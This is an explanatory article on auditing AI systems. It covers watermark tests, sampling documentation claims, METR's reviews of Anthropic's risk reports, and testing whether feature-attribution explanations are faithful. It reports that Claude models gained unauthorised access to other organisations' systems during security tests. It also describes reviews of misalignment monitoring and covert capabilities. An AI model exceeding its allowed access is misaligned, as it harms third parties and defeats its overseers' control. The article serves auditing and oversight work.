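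Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the Index's 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top.

### Marks that a machine can test

Article 50 of the AI Act covers systems that interact with people or generate content, and some of its duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The bank's chatbot must make clear that it is an AI system. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's July 2026 guidelines on Article 50, reports that a general banner saying "Services on this website use AI" is not enough. The notice has to appear at the point of interaction, and a system that gives financial advice may need to repeat it. Someone still has to judge whether a particular notice is clear.

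Another duty in the same article is easier to test. Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect their origin. The mark might be a watermark (a pattern in the content that software can find) or signed information attached to the file. A tester can run a detector on a thousand files and count the results, without judging whether anything is "appropriate" or "sufficiently transparent".

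The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they define the four qualities that Article 50 requires of a marking system. As DLA Piper summarises the definitions, each suggests a test:

| Quality | Meaning | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can distinguish AI-generated content | Count how many outputs the detector recognises |
| Reliable | The system works accurately across the variety of content it produces | Repeat the count for each type of output |
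| Robust | The marks survive common alterations and attacks | Repeat the count on altered copies |
| Interoperable | Other companies' systems can detect the marks | Repeat the count with another company's detector |

The guidelines accompany a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in final form on June 10, 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed by August, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Signing commits an organisation to the code but does not test whether it complies. Open Future describes three companies that signed the earlier code, on general-purpose models, and then released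 new models without the training-data summary it commits them to.

Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* and found that 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking. Only four (8%) adequately labelled deepfakes, which are realistic but false depictions of people, places or events. The second figure depends on a strict reading of the Act, because they required a visible label in the image itself and did not accept a notice elsewhere on the screen.

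Rijsbosch and colleagues say that they were not evaluating compliance, because the rules would not apply for more than a year. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, so the study is most useful as a baseline to compare with a repeat. They also identify a conflict of interest that may persist, in that many customers want images with no sign that AI made them.

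Outsiders need the right detector for this kind of test. When the study came out, Google offered an open-source detection tool, but Meta had not shared the model needed to detect its invisible watermark. An outsider who finds no mark may just lack the detector for it. Even with every detector, the absence of a mark does not prove that a person made the content, because some AI-generated content is exempt and some predates the rules. Nor does a mark show that the content is accurate. The bank's chatbot could give an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal in a correctly marked reply.

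### When 190 out of 200 is enough

Suppose the bank adds a voice to its chatbot, so the marking duty applies to the spoken replies. A tester picks 200 of these replies at random, runs the detector on them and finds the mark in 190.

The rate in the sample is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. (If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.) The bank would pass if the rule required a rate of at least 90% and fail if it required 99%. If the rule required 95%, the sample would be inconclusive. A tester who found marks on 1,900 of 2,000 replies would get a narrower interval, from about 94% to 96%, but it would still include 95%.

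The definitions in DLA Piper's account contain no percentages. The Commission, a standards body, or a court after the first dispute could set a threshold. Until then, the bank can choose its own threshold.

An overall rate can also hide failures concentrated in one type of content. Suppose 20 of the 200 replies lasted less than two seconds, and all ten unmarked replies were among them. The system would mark every longer reply but only half of the short ones. It might pass a test of effectiveness but fail a test of reliability, which depends on performance across different types of content.

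The detector also needs to be tested on recordings of real people. If 100 of 10,000 recordings are AI-generated, a detector that recognises 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the human recordings would raise 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. More than half of its alarms would be false, although both error rates sound low. A threshold for missed marks therefore needs to be paired with one for false alarms. The right limit for false alarms depends on how rare AI-generated recordings are where people use the detector.

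## How can an auditor tell whether documentation is true?

The researchers who graded public summaries of training data did not have the training data to check the answers against. An auditor with access to the company can take a written claim, find the record behind it, and repeat the work that produced the record.

### From a sentence to a record

An auditor starts by listing a document's claims. Suppose the bank's technical file includes this sentence: "We validated the model on recent data, and it performs well for all age groups." That sentence contains at least three claims: someone validated the model, the data were recent, and the model performs well in every age group. The last two are too vague to check.

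*SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), lists what a checkable claim must specify, including the population, the time interval, the measure and the version of the data. None of the 121 works it reviews formally specifies how to rewrite a loose claim in this way, so the rewriting remains a matter of judgement. The auditor should ask the bank what "recent" and "well" mean, and write down the answer, before looking at any results, so that the bank can't choose whichever meaning the results support.

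Next, the auditor traces each claim to the most direct record available, such as completed survey forms rather than a slide summarising them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a February 2026 report on the risk that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, citing an internal survey on use of the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Auditors need a way to report both findings, because a claim can be true even when the document doesn't support it.

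Sometimes no record exists. According to Verma and colleagues, the AI industry often treats documenting data and testing as time-consuming and optional. When a record is missing, the auditor should report the claim as unsupported, not false.

### Three claims about the credit model

Suppose the auditor picks out three claims from the bank's file:

- The model ranks a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted 81% of the time.
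- Version 4.2 has scored every application since March 1.
- A loan officer reviews every refusal before the letter goes out.

The bank bases its accuracy claim on a test with 20,000 past loans. The auditor obtains the loans and the model, reruns the test and gets 81%. This check, known as re-performance, confirms that the bank reported its result correctly. But the auditor then compares the test loans with the training data and finds 6,000 loans in both. Without those loans, accuracy drops to 76%, which is a better guide to how the model will do with new applicants. An auditor without access to the training data would have missed the overlap and approved the 81%.

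To check the version claim, the auditor compares a cryptographic hash of the model file the bank approved with a hash of the file on the main scoring server. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The two hashes match. The auditor then reruns 500 logged applications, and 496 of them give the logged score, including the applicant's 571. The other four are the only ones in the sample that came through the bank's mobile app, and their logged scores match version 4.1 because nobody had updated the app's server. The app's logs still show "4.2" because a programmer had typed the number into a settings file, so an auditor who relied on the version field would have missed the problem.

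The logs record only the final decision, not whether anybody looked at the file, so they can't settle the claim about loan officers. The auditor interviews the head of lending and four officers separately, and asks the officers to describe what they did yesterday instead of what the policy requires. The head of lending believes officers read every file, but three officers describe approving the day's refusals in a single batch. The auditor then checks the document system, which shows that officers opened 60 of last month's 900 refused applications. If the auditor had interviewed everyone together, the officers might have repeated their manager's answer, and the auditor might never have checked the document system.

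### How many claims to check

A large bank's files may contain thousands of claims, so the auditor checks a sample. If a proportion *p* of the claims are false, the chance that a random sample of *n* claims includes none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To keep the chance of missing them all to 5% or less, the auditor needs to check at least log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − *p*) claims.

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Claims to check, with no errors found |
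|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of claims to check is roughly 3 divided by the error rate the auditor wants to rule out with 95% confidence. If 5% or more of the claims were false, an auditor who checked 59 would find at least one false claim at least 95% of the time. A sample of 59 with no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, though the documentation may still contain some errors. To tolerate one error in the sample and still rule out 5%, the auditor must check 93 claims, and must decide this in advance. Short documents need smaller samples. In a file of 120 claims, checking 47 and finding no errors is enough to rule out six or more false ones.

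This arithmetic holds only if the auditor chooses the claims at random from a complete list. If the bank picks the 59 claims, a clean result is almost no evidence about the rest, because the bank can pick claims it knows to be true. The auditor should draw the sample and also check that the list is complete. If the bank's export of applications leaves out the mobile app, no sample from that export, however large, will reveal the outdated model.

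Companies can also leave things out by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out a set of transcripts that belonged in that group. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in the omitted set.

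Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Random sampling is poorly suited to finding incidents this rare. If there were only four, an auditor would have to read more than half of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a random sample of 299 would include one about once in 400,000 attempts. A targeted search works better, but nobody knows exactly what it misses. Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the search works on incidents of that kind.

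The bank has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 119 of the 120 claims in its file are true and the false one is "The model does not use nationality." A random sample of 47 claims would miss it 61% of the time. An auditor should therefore check every claim where an error would be serious, and sample the rest.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can confirm | What the auditor cannot confirm |
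|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system responds to inputs the auditor chooses, and how accurate it is on the auditor's own data | Whether real applicants get the same model |
| Model internals | Which inputs enter the calculation, and whether the deployed file is the approved one | Where the training data came from, and whether test cases were among them |
| Training data and internal records | The data's origin, past decisions, approvals and failed tests | Anything that nobody recorded or that the company withheld |

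An auditor who could only send queries to the bank's model would not have reliably caught any of the three problems above. Queries are still useful because they produce evidence the bank did not write. Access to a language model's internals also lets auditors use interpretability tools, which analyse the model's computations. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body can access the trained model only as a last resort.

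In practice, companies offer a mixture of direct access and information they supply themselves. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model, read its raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a small number of its own tests over ten working days. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that for a longer study of Anthropic between August and October, METR had internal metrics and interviews but neither requested nor received access to unreleased models. All three count as outside evaluations, but each could confirm different claims.

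Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale that would make such differences visible. It covers the safety and security claims of companies whose models are within about a year of the best available. There are four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for all of these companies.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
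- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** are not yet technically and organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Auditors cannot yet rule out deception, though few documents on AI auditing state this plainly. An auditor can find mistakes, or a claim that its writer hoped nobody would check, but a company that fabricated its records consistently could probably defeat current auditing methods.

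Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, since a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The paper's argument that publication alone is not enough is still strong, because some relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret.

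### A public risk report checked against internal evidence

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one, so a reviewer can compare what the company published with what it knew. One section, on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), sets out its argument as eight numbered claims, including that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". An auditor's first job is to list the claims, and Anthropic had already done part of it.

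Three METR staff members read the internal version and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

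The finding about monitoring matters most for testing documentation, because every public sentence about the monitoring could be accurate and readers would still get too favourable an impression. Tracing those sentences to their records would not reveal this, so an auditor also has to ask which relevant records the company left out. For example, the bank's file might describe nine good tests of the credit model and omit a tenth.

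However, the review was not a full audit, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on the internal report, which Anthropic also wrote, so the reviewers could compare one Anthropic document with another but could not trace either to the monitoring logs. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

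METR had much more access when it examined the same report's section on automated research. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

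The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, so an auditor who marks claims only as true or false would have to pass it. It would still do badly against IEEE 7001's advice to avoid disclosures that are "technically true" but framed to mislead.

### Who decides what the auditor can publish

An auditor's findings help outsiders only if the auditor can publish them. The terms changed considerably during 2026.

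| Work | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Company information and brief testing | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
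| Study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Internal metrics and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
| METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | A scope agreed with each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

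Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the employee-like access on October 15. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

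A company's redactions can still do harm after it loses the veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is a good practice for any audit with confidential parts. Readers then know where evidence is missing, though they still have to trust METR about what that evidence contained.

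Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to deserve this trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

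METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it does not simply approve what it is shown, but it still lacks a regulator's authority. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. If the invented bank refused to hand over the records from its mobile app, a supervisor could compel it to. If Anthropic refused a request from METR, METR could only tell the public, and only while the terms allowed it to publish.

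### Proving which model produced a score

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. Suppose the bank publishes the hash of its approved model, which commits the bank to that model without revealing it. When the model scores an applicant, the bank can also produce a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. Here, the proof would show that the model with this hash, given these inputs, produced a score of 571. The applicant's lawyer could verify the proof without seeing the model.

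Hardware attestation gives similar assurance. A processor with a protected area measures the software it loads and signs that measurement with a key built into the chip. An auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved version. This check would have exposed the old model on the app's server. The auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer, though, and an attacker who extracts the key could forge the signature.

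The two methods differ greatly in cost. Published figures from a few years ago give a rough idea, though newer systems are likely to be faster:

- Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*, needed 250 seconds to prove a decision tree's accuracy on 5,000 records with 54 inputs each. The bank's model combines many such trees, so a comparable proof would take longer.
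- Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for every reply from a chatbot, but feasible for a few disputed ones.
- Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured the slowdown from running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips, and found that it was below 7% for most typical queries.

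The bank could therefore afford attestation for every application, and zero-knowledge proofs for the few that end in a dispute.

Neither method can establish that 571 is a good measure of the applicant's risk. If a clerk enters the applicant's time at the current address as four months instead of four years, the proof will still correctly show that the approved model produced 571 from the wrong input. The methods also cover only the decisions the bank submits. To show that no application went to a different model, the bank would need a rule that no decision is valid without a proof, and an auditor would have to compare the number of proofs with the number of letters sent.

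## Can an auditor test whether an explanation matches the model?

After confirming that the approved model produced the score of 571, an auditor still needs to check the reasons in the refusal letter. The letter names high card balances and a short time at the current address. This explanation is faithful if those two inputs lowered the score more than any others did. To test this, the auditor needs a definition of how much an input lowers a score, a way to measure it, and a pass mark.

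### Do the explainability standards set a pass mark?

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the property most directly. It proposes that an explainable system should meet four conditions: it should give reasons, its audience should understand them, they should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only where it is reliable. The third principle, "explanation accuracy", is close to faithfulness. It is separate from the accuracy of the decision, since a bank can be right that someone will default and wrong about why its model predicted it. The principle does not specify a metric, partly because a short explanation for a layperson has to omit detail that an expert would want. In 2021 researchers were still developing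 such metrics.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), describes methods and gives guidance on when to use them. A March 2025 draft defines "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. An auditor could test this by using the reasons in the bank's letters to predict other decisions and counting the correct predictions. However, any target figure in such a document would be advice, and a high count would not prove that the explanation matches the model. Phillips and colleagues cite work showing that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead people about why the model made them.

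IEEE 2894 is a guide to building explainable systems (IEEE, 2024). IEEE says it offers "measurable solutions" for evaluating them, but the qualities it lists are availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, not whether an explanation matches the model. A planned IEEE standard may be stricter. According to the working group's page, *P2976 XAI*, it will define requirements that a system must meet to be recognised as explainable, with separate categories for partly and fully explainable systems.

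*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), requires designers to document the system's purpose, its data sources and who is liable for errors, to list the events it logs, and to publish its expected accuracy. None of these requirements tests whether an explanation matches the model. Accuracy, for example, can be reported as precision and recall. A program that labels eight animals as dogs when only five are, and misses seven other dogs, has a precision of 5/8 and a recall of 5/12. The bank could calculate both measures for predicted defaults, but neither would change if it replaced the reasons in every letter with random ones.

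None of the four sets a binding threshold for faithfulness. This helps explain why checks derived from the EU AI Act can give credit for using a recognised explanation technique without testing its results.

### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution is a number for how much one input contributed to an output. The best-known way to calculate feature attributions comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the tool Scania's engineers used, applies the idea to machine learning.

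For a credit score, the players are the inputs. What they divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, which is a reference applicant. Start from the baseline and switch its inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

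φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in score from switching input *i* to the applicant's value. The first is the proportion of all possible switching orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

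Forty inputs have about 1.1 trillion such combinations, so software has to use shortcuts. For models made of decision trees, like the bank's, there are shortcuts that give exact answers. For many other models, the software uses a sample of the combinations, so two runs can give slightly different answers.

### One applicant, two main reasons

An auditor can check a model with two inputs by hand. Suppose the score is 2 × income + 3 × history, with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 10. An applicant with an income of 4 and a history of 5 scores 23.

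A baseline with an income of 8 and a history of 7 scores 37. Switching income first lowers the score from 37 to 29, and switching it after history lowers the score from 31 to 23, a drop of 8 points in either order. Switching history lowers the score by 6 points. The next example raises the baseline's history from 7 to 8.

| Baseline (income, history) | Baseline score | Contribution of income | Contribution of history | Main reason for refusal |
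|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 37 | 2 × (4 − 8) = −8 | 3 × (5 − 7) = −6 | Income |
| (8, 8) | 40 | 2 × (4 − 8) = −8 | 3 × (5 − 8) = −9 | History |

Both answers are exact for the same model and the same applicant, but they use different baselines. The first might compare the applicant with the average successful applicant this year, and the second with the average from last year. An auditor cannot call either letter wrong unless a rule already specifies the baseline.

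A baseline that only just passes can show the applicant what went wrong, but the explanation depends on which baseline is chosen, because many different people only just pass. If the cut-off is 30, both (6, 6) and (9, 4) score exactly 30. Against the first, the applicant loses 4 points for income and 3 for history. Against the second, the applicant loses 10 points for income but gains 3 for history, so the same credit history now counts in the applicant's favour.

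SHAP often compares the applicant with a whole reference dataset and averages the results, but somebody still has to choose the dataset, and that choice can change the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with an invented dataset of two groups, which it suggests imagining as men and women applying for credit. The researchers explained the same decision about one person twice, first using only that person's group as the reference and then using everybody. The change moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. If a bank compares women only with other women, its letters can never give sex as a reason, because everyone in the comparison has the same value.

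A standard can fix this. The sample rule in the first section left the calculation of the two main inputs to an "Annex A", which would have to specify the algorithm, its settings, the reference dataset and how to handle near-ties. Each letter would then have one right answer, which an auditor could recalculate.

### What a correct attribution can leave out

Two models can treat an applicant very differently and still produce the same attribution. Suppose a model deducts 10 points under one of the rules below. The baseline has neither problem, and the applicant has both.

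| Rule | Contribution of each input | Points regained by fixing one problem | Points regained by fixing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 10 if card balances are high **and** the address is recent | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| Deduct 10 if card balances are high **or** the address is recent | −5 | 0 | 10 |

The applicant would get the same letter under either rule, but paying off the cards would recover all the points under the first rule and none under the second.

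*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much more general result about methods, such as Shapley values, whose contributions add up to the full difference and combine in a simple way when two models are added together. Whatever attribution an input receives, there is a model that gives it the same attribution but behaves in any chosen way near the applicant's value. Someone who sees only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the score. To test whether the advice in a letter works, an auditor should change that input in the logged application and rerun the model.

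Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. The bank's forty inputs might include both card balances and the share of the credit limit in use, which usually rise together. If the bank trains two equally accurate models, one may rely mostly on the balances and the other mostly on the share. A faithful ranking must place balances above the share for the first model and below it for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) sets out this argument with a computer-checked proof.

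The same paper calculates how unequal the attributions can become. For gradient-boosted trees, the type of model the bank uses, the theoretical ratio between the attributions of two correlated inputs is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one input gets about 5.3 times the attribution of the other, although the paper adjusts the formula to fit experiments. A bank that retrains every quarter could give applicants a different main reason each time, even if their scores hardly changed. It could avoid this by reporting the two inputs together, for instance as "how much you owe on your cards". *The Attribution Impossibility* also offers a template for disclosing the instability.

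### Deletion and insertion

When no rule fixes the method for calculating an explanation, an auditor has to test it against the model's behaviour instead of recalculating it. The most common approach is deletion. Phillips and colleagues describe a version for images, in which researchers removed the pixels marked as most important in an explanation and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. At the bank, an auditor would replace the card balances with a neutral value, rerun the model, and check whether the score rose more than it did after replacing an input not mentioned in the letter. An insertion test starts with a blank case and adds the supposedly important inputs first.

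The neutral value is another baseline, so the result again depends on which baseline the auditor chooses. The letter that gives income as the main reason for a score of 23 passes if the auditor replaces each input with its value from (8, 7), because income moves the score by 8 and history by 6. With values from (8, 8), the letter fails because history moves the score by 9 and income still moves it by 8.

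Deletion can also create applicants who could not exist. Changing "number of missed card payments" to the average for someone who has never had a card produces a combination absent from the training data, so the model's score for it may mean little. One remedy is to remove the inputs, retrain the model and measure how much worse it becomes. *F-FIDELITY* points out that retraining can leak information from the explanation into the new model, which makes comparisons unfair. Its own method fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs without using the explanation, then tests with similar masks. In experiments where good explanation methods were deliberately degraded to create a known ranking, this method recovered the ranking better than earlier metrics did. However, the auditor would still be testing a fine-tuned copy, not the model that refused the loan.

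### Randomisation and agreement

Randomisation checks test whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. In a 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues measured how much the pixels highlighted by explanations changed when the network changed. If explanations stay the same after someone scrambles the model, they cannot describe what it learned. Bordt and colleagues accept that these checks can rule out unreasonable methods.

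Their own results suggest that SHAP can come close to failing such a check. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained it again on random labels. In the example they show, the SHAP explanations for the two versions were hard to tell apart. This may be partly because an attribution depends on the applicant as well as the model. In the two-input example, each contribution is a weight multiplied by the distance from the baseline, so an unusual value tends to produce a large contribution under many different weights. Passing the check is also weak evidence that an explanation matches the model, because an explanation with every sign reversed would change along with the model and still be wrong.

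An auditor could instead run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. They often don't, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction about one person, made by a gradient-boosted model with 12 inputs. SHAP assigned a large contribution to the first input, while a method called DiCE assigned the largest to the ninth. The two methods define importance differently, so their disagreement does not show that either is wrong. Agreement also proves little if the methods share an assumption. For example, two versions of SHAP that use the same unsuitable reference dataset could agree perfectly.

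### Testing the tests

The best way to evaluate a faithfulness metric is to try it on explanations known to be right. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) did this and found that every metric they tried indicated a lack of fidelity. The best deviated by 30% from the value a perfect explanation should receive. If that value were 1, a perfect explanation would score about 0.7 and fail a standard with a pass mark of 0.8. They concluded that current metrics were not reliable enough for real use.

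Tests that use known answers are also limited, because researchers can be sure of the right explanation only for simple or artificial models. A metric that works on those may fail on a model with forty interacting inputs.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) report in a systematic review that the field still lacks standard evaluation protocols and consensus on metrics. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues that reliable metrics could support insurance, procurement and certification. These uses are also a reason not to adopt a poor metric too early, because once a certificate depends on a score, companies will choose explanation methods that raise it.

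An explanation may also get a perfect faithfulness score and still be worthless. "The bank refused your application because your score was below 600" is entirely faithful but adds nothing to the refusal. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation must also contain information not already present in the prediction. One of its examples is the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in an input. The output of a model made of decision trees changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the bank used such a model, a letter reporting a gradient of zero for each of forty inputs would be correct but uninformative. Any standard that sets a threshold for faithfulness therefore also needs to require that explanations add information beyond the prediction.

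### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

The discussion so far has assumed that the bank is trying to explain its model honestly. Bordt and colleagues argue that this assumption is wrong for most legally required explanations. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides want different things. Their main example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan, where the applicant may want to contest the decision and the bank would like a decision that nobody can contest.

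The argument is about post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm produces after an opaque model has made its decision. People want these explanations so they can trust a system, challenge it or do better next time, all of which require the explanation to be true. But a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, only many reasonable ways to summarise how it behaves. The bank picks the explanation method, its settings and the reference dataset, so it can select whichever explanation suits it, and an outsider cannot prove the choice wrong.

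The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions but could give different explanations even where they agreed. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, leave just as much choice. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a typical opaque model allowed more than 100 such explanations per person. Fewer than half of those that worked for a gradient-boosted model also worked for a logistic regression. Developers can also deliberately build models that give misleading explanations.

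Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. For example, the examiner could look for discrimination by running matched applications through the model and comparing the results. This is good advice for an auditor, but it does not help the applicant who scored 571 and wants to know what to change. The conflict of interest may also be weaker when an auditor returns every year because, as Bordt and colleagues note, an explainer has more reason to be truthful in a long relationship than in a single exchange.

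Explanations can still help an auditor who tests the model directly. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that an auditor who received explanations needed significantly fewer queries on average, although the theoretical worst cases were much less encouraging. However, it leaves auditing with incorrect explanations, the kind Bordt and colleagues worry about, to future work.

The auditor's choice of what to check also affects the bank's incentives. If the auditor tests only the inputs named in each letter, the bank can hide an embarrassing one by leaving it out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that using a small part of a fixed testing budget on factors chosen regardless of the explanation removes this incentive. Its experiments used explanations written by language models, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose the auditor tests two named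 inputs per letter and three chosen at random from the 38 unnamed ones. A given hidden input has an 8% chance of being tested in one letter, but a 98% chance of being tested at least once in 50 letters.

### How many explanations would outsiders need?

Applicants could pool their letters and look for contradictions without access to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold within a region around the applicant, such as "the model refuses people with balances above £8,000 and less than a year at their address". The explanation's error is how often the model's decisions inside the region differ from the rule. An auditor wants to estimate how many applicants received an explanation whose error exceeds some limit.

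To check a rule, the auditor needs other people who fall inside its region. If the smallest region covers a fraction λ of all applicants, the number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with much less data than this, every auditing method will fail on some combination of model and explanations, and that with enough data, a method exists that works. To expect 30 cases inside a region, an auditor would need about 3,000 cases if the region covers one applicant in 100, and 30 million if it covers one in a million.

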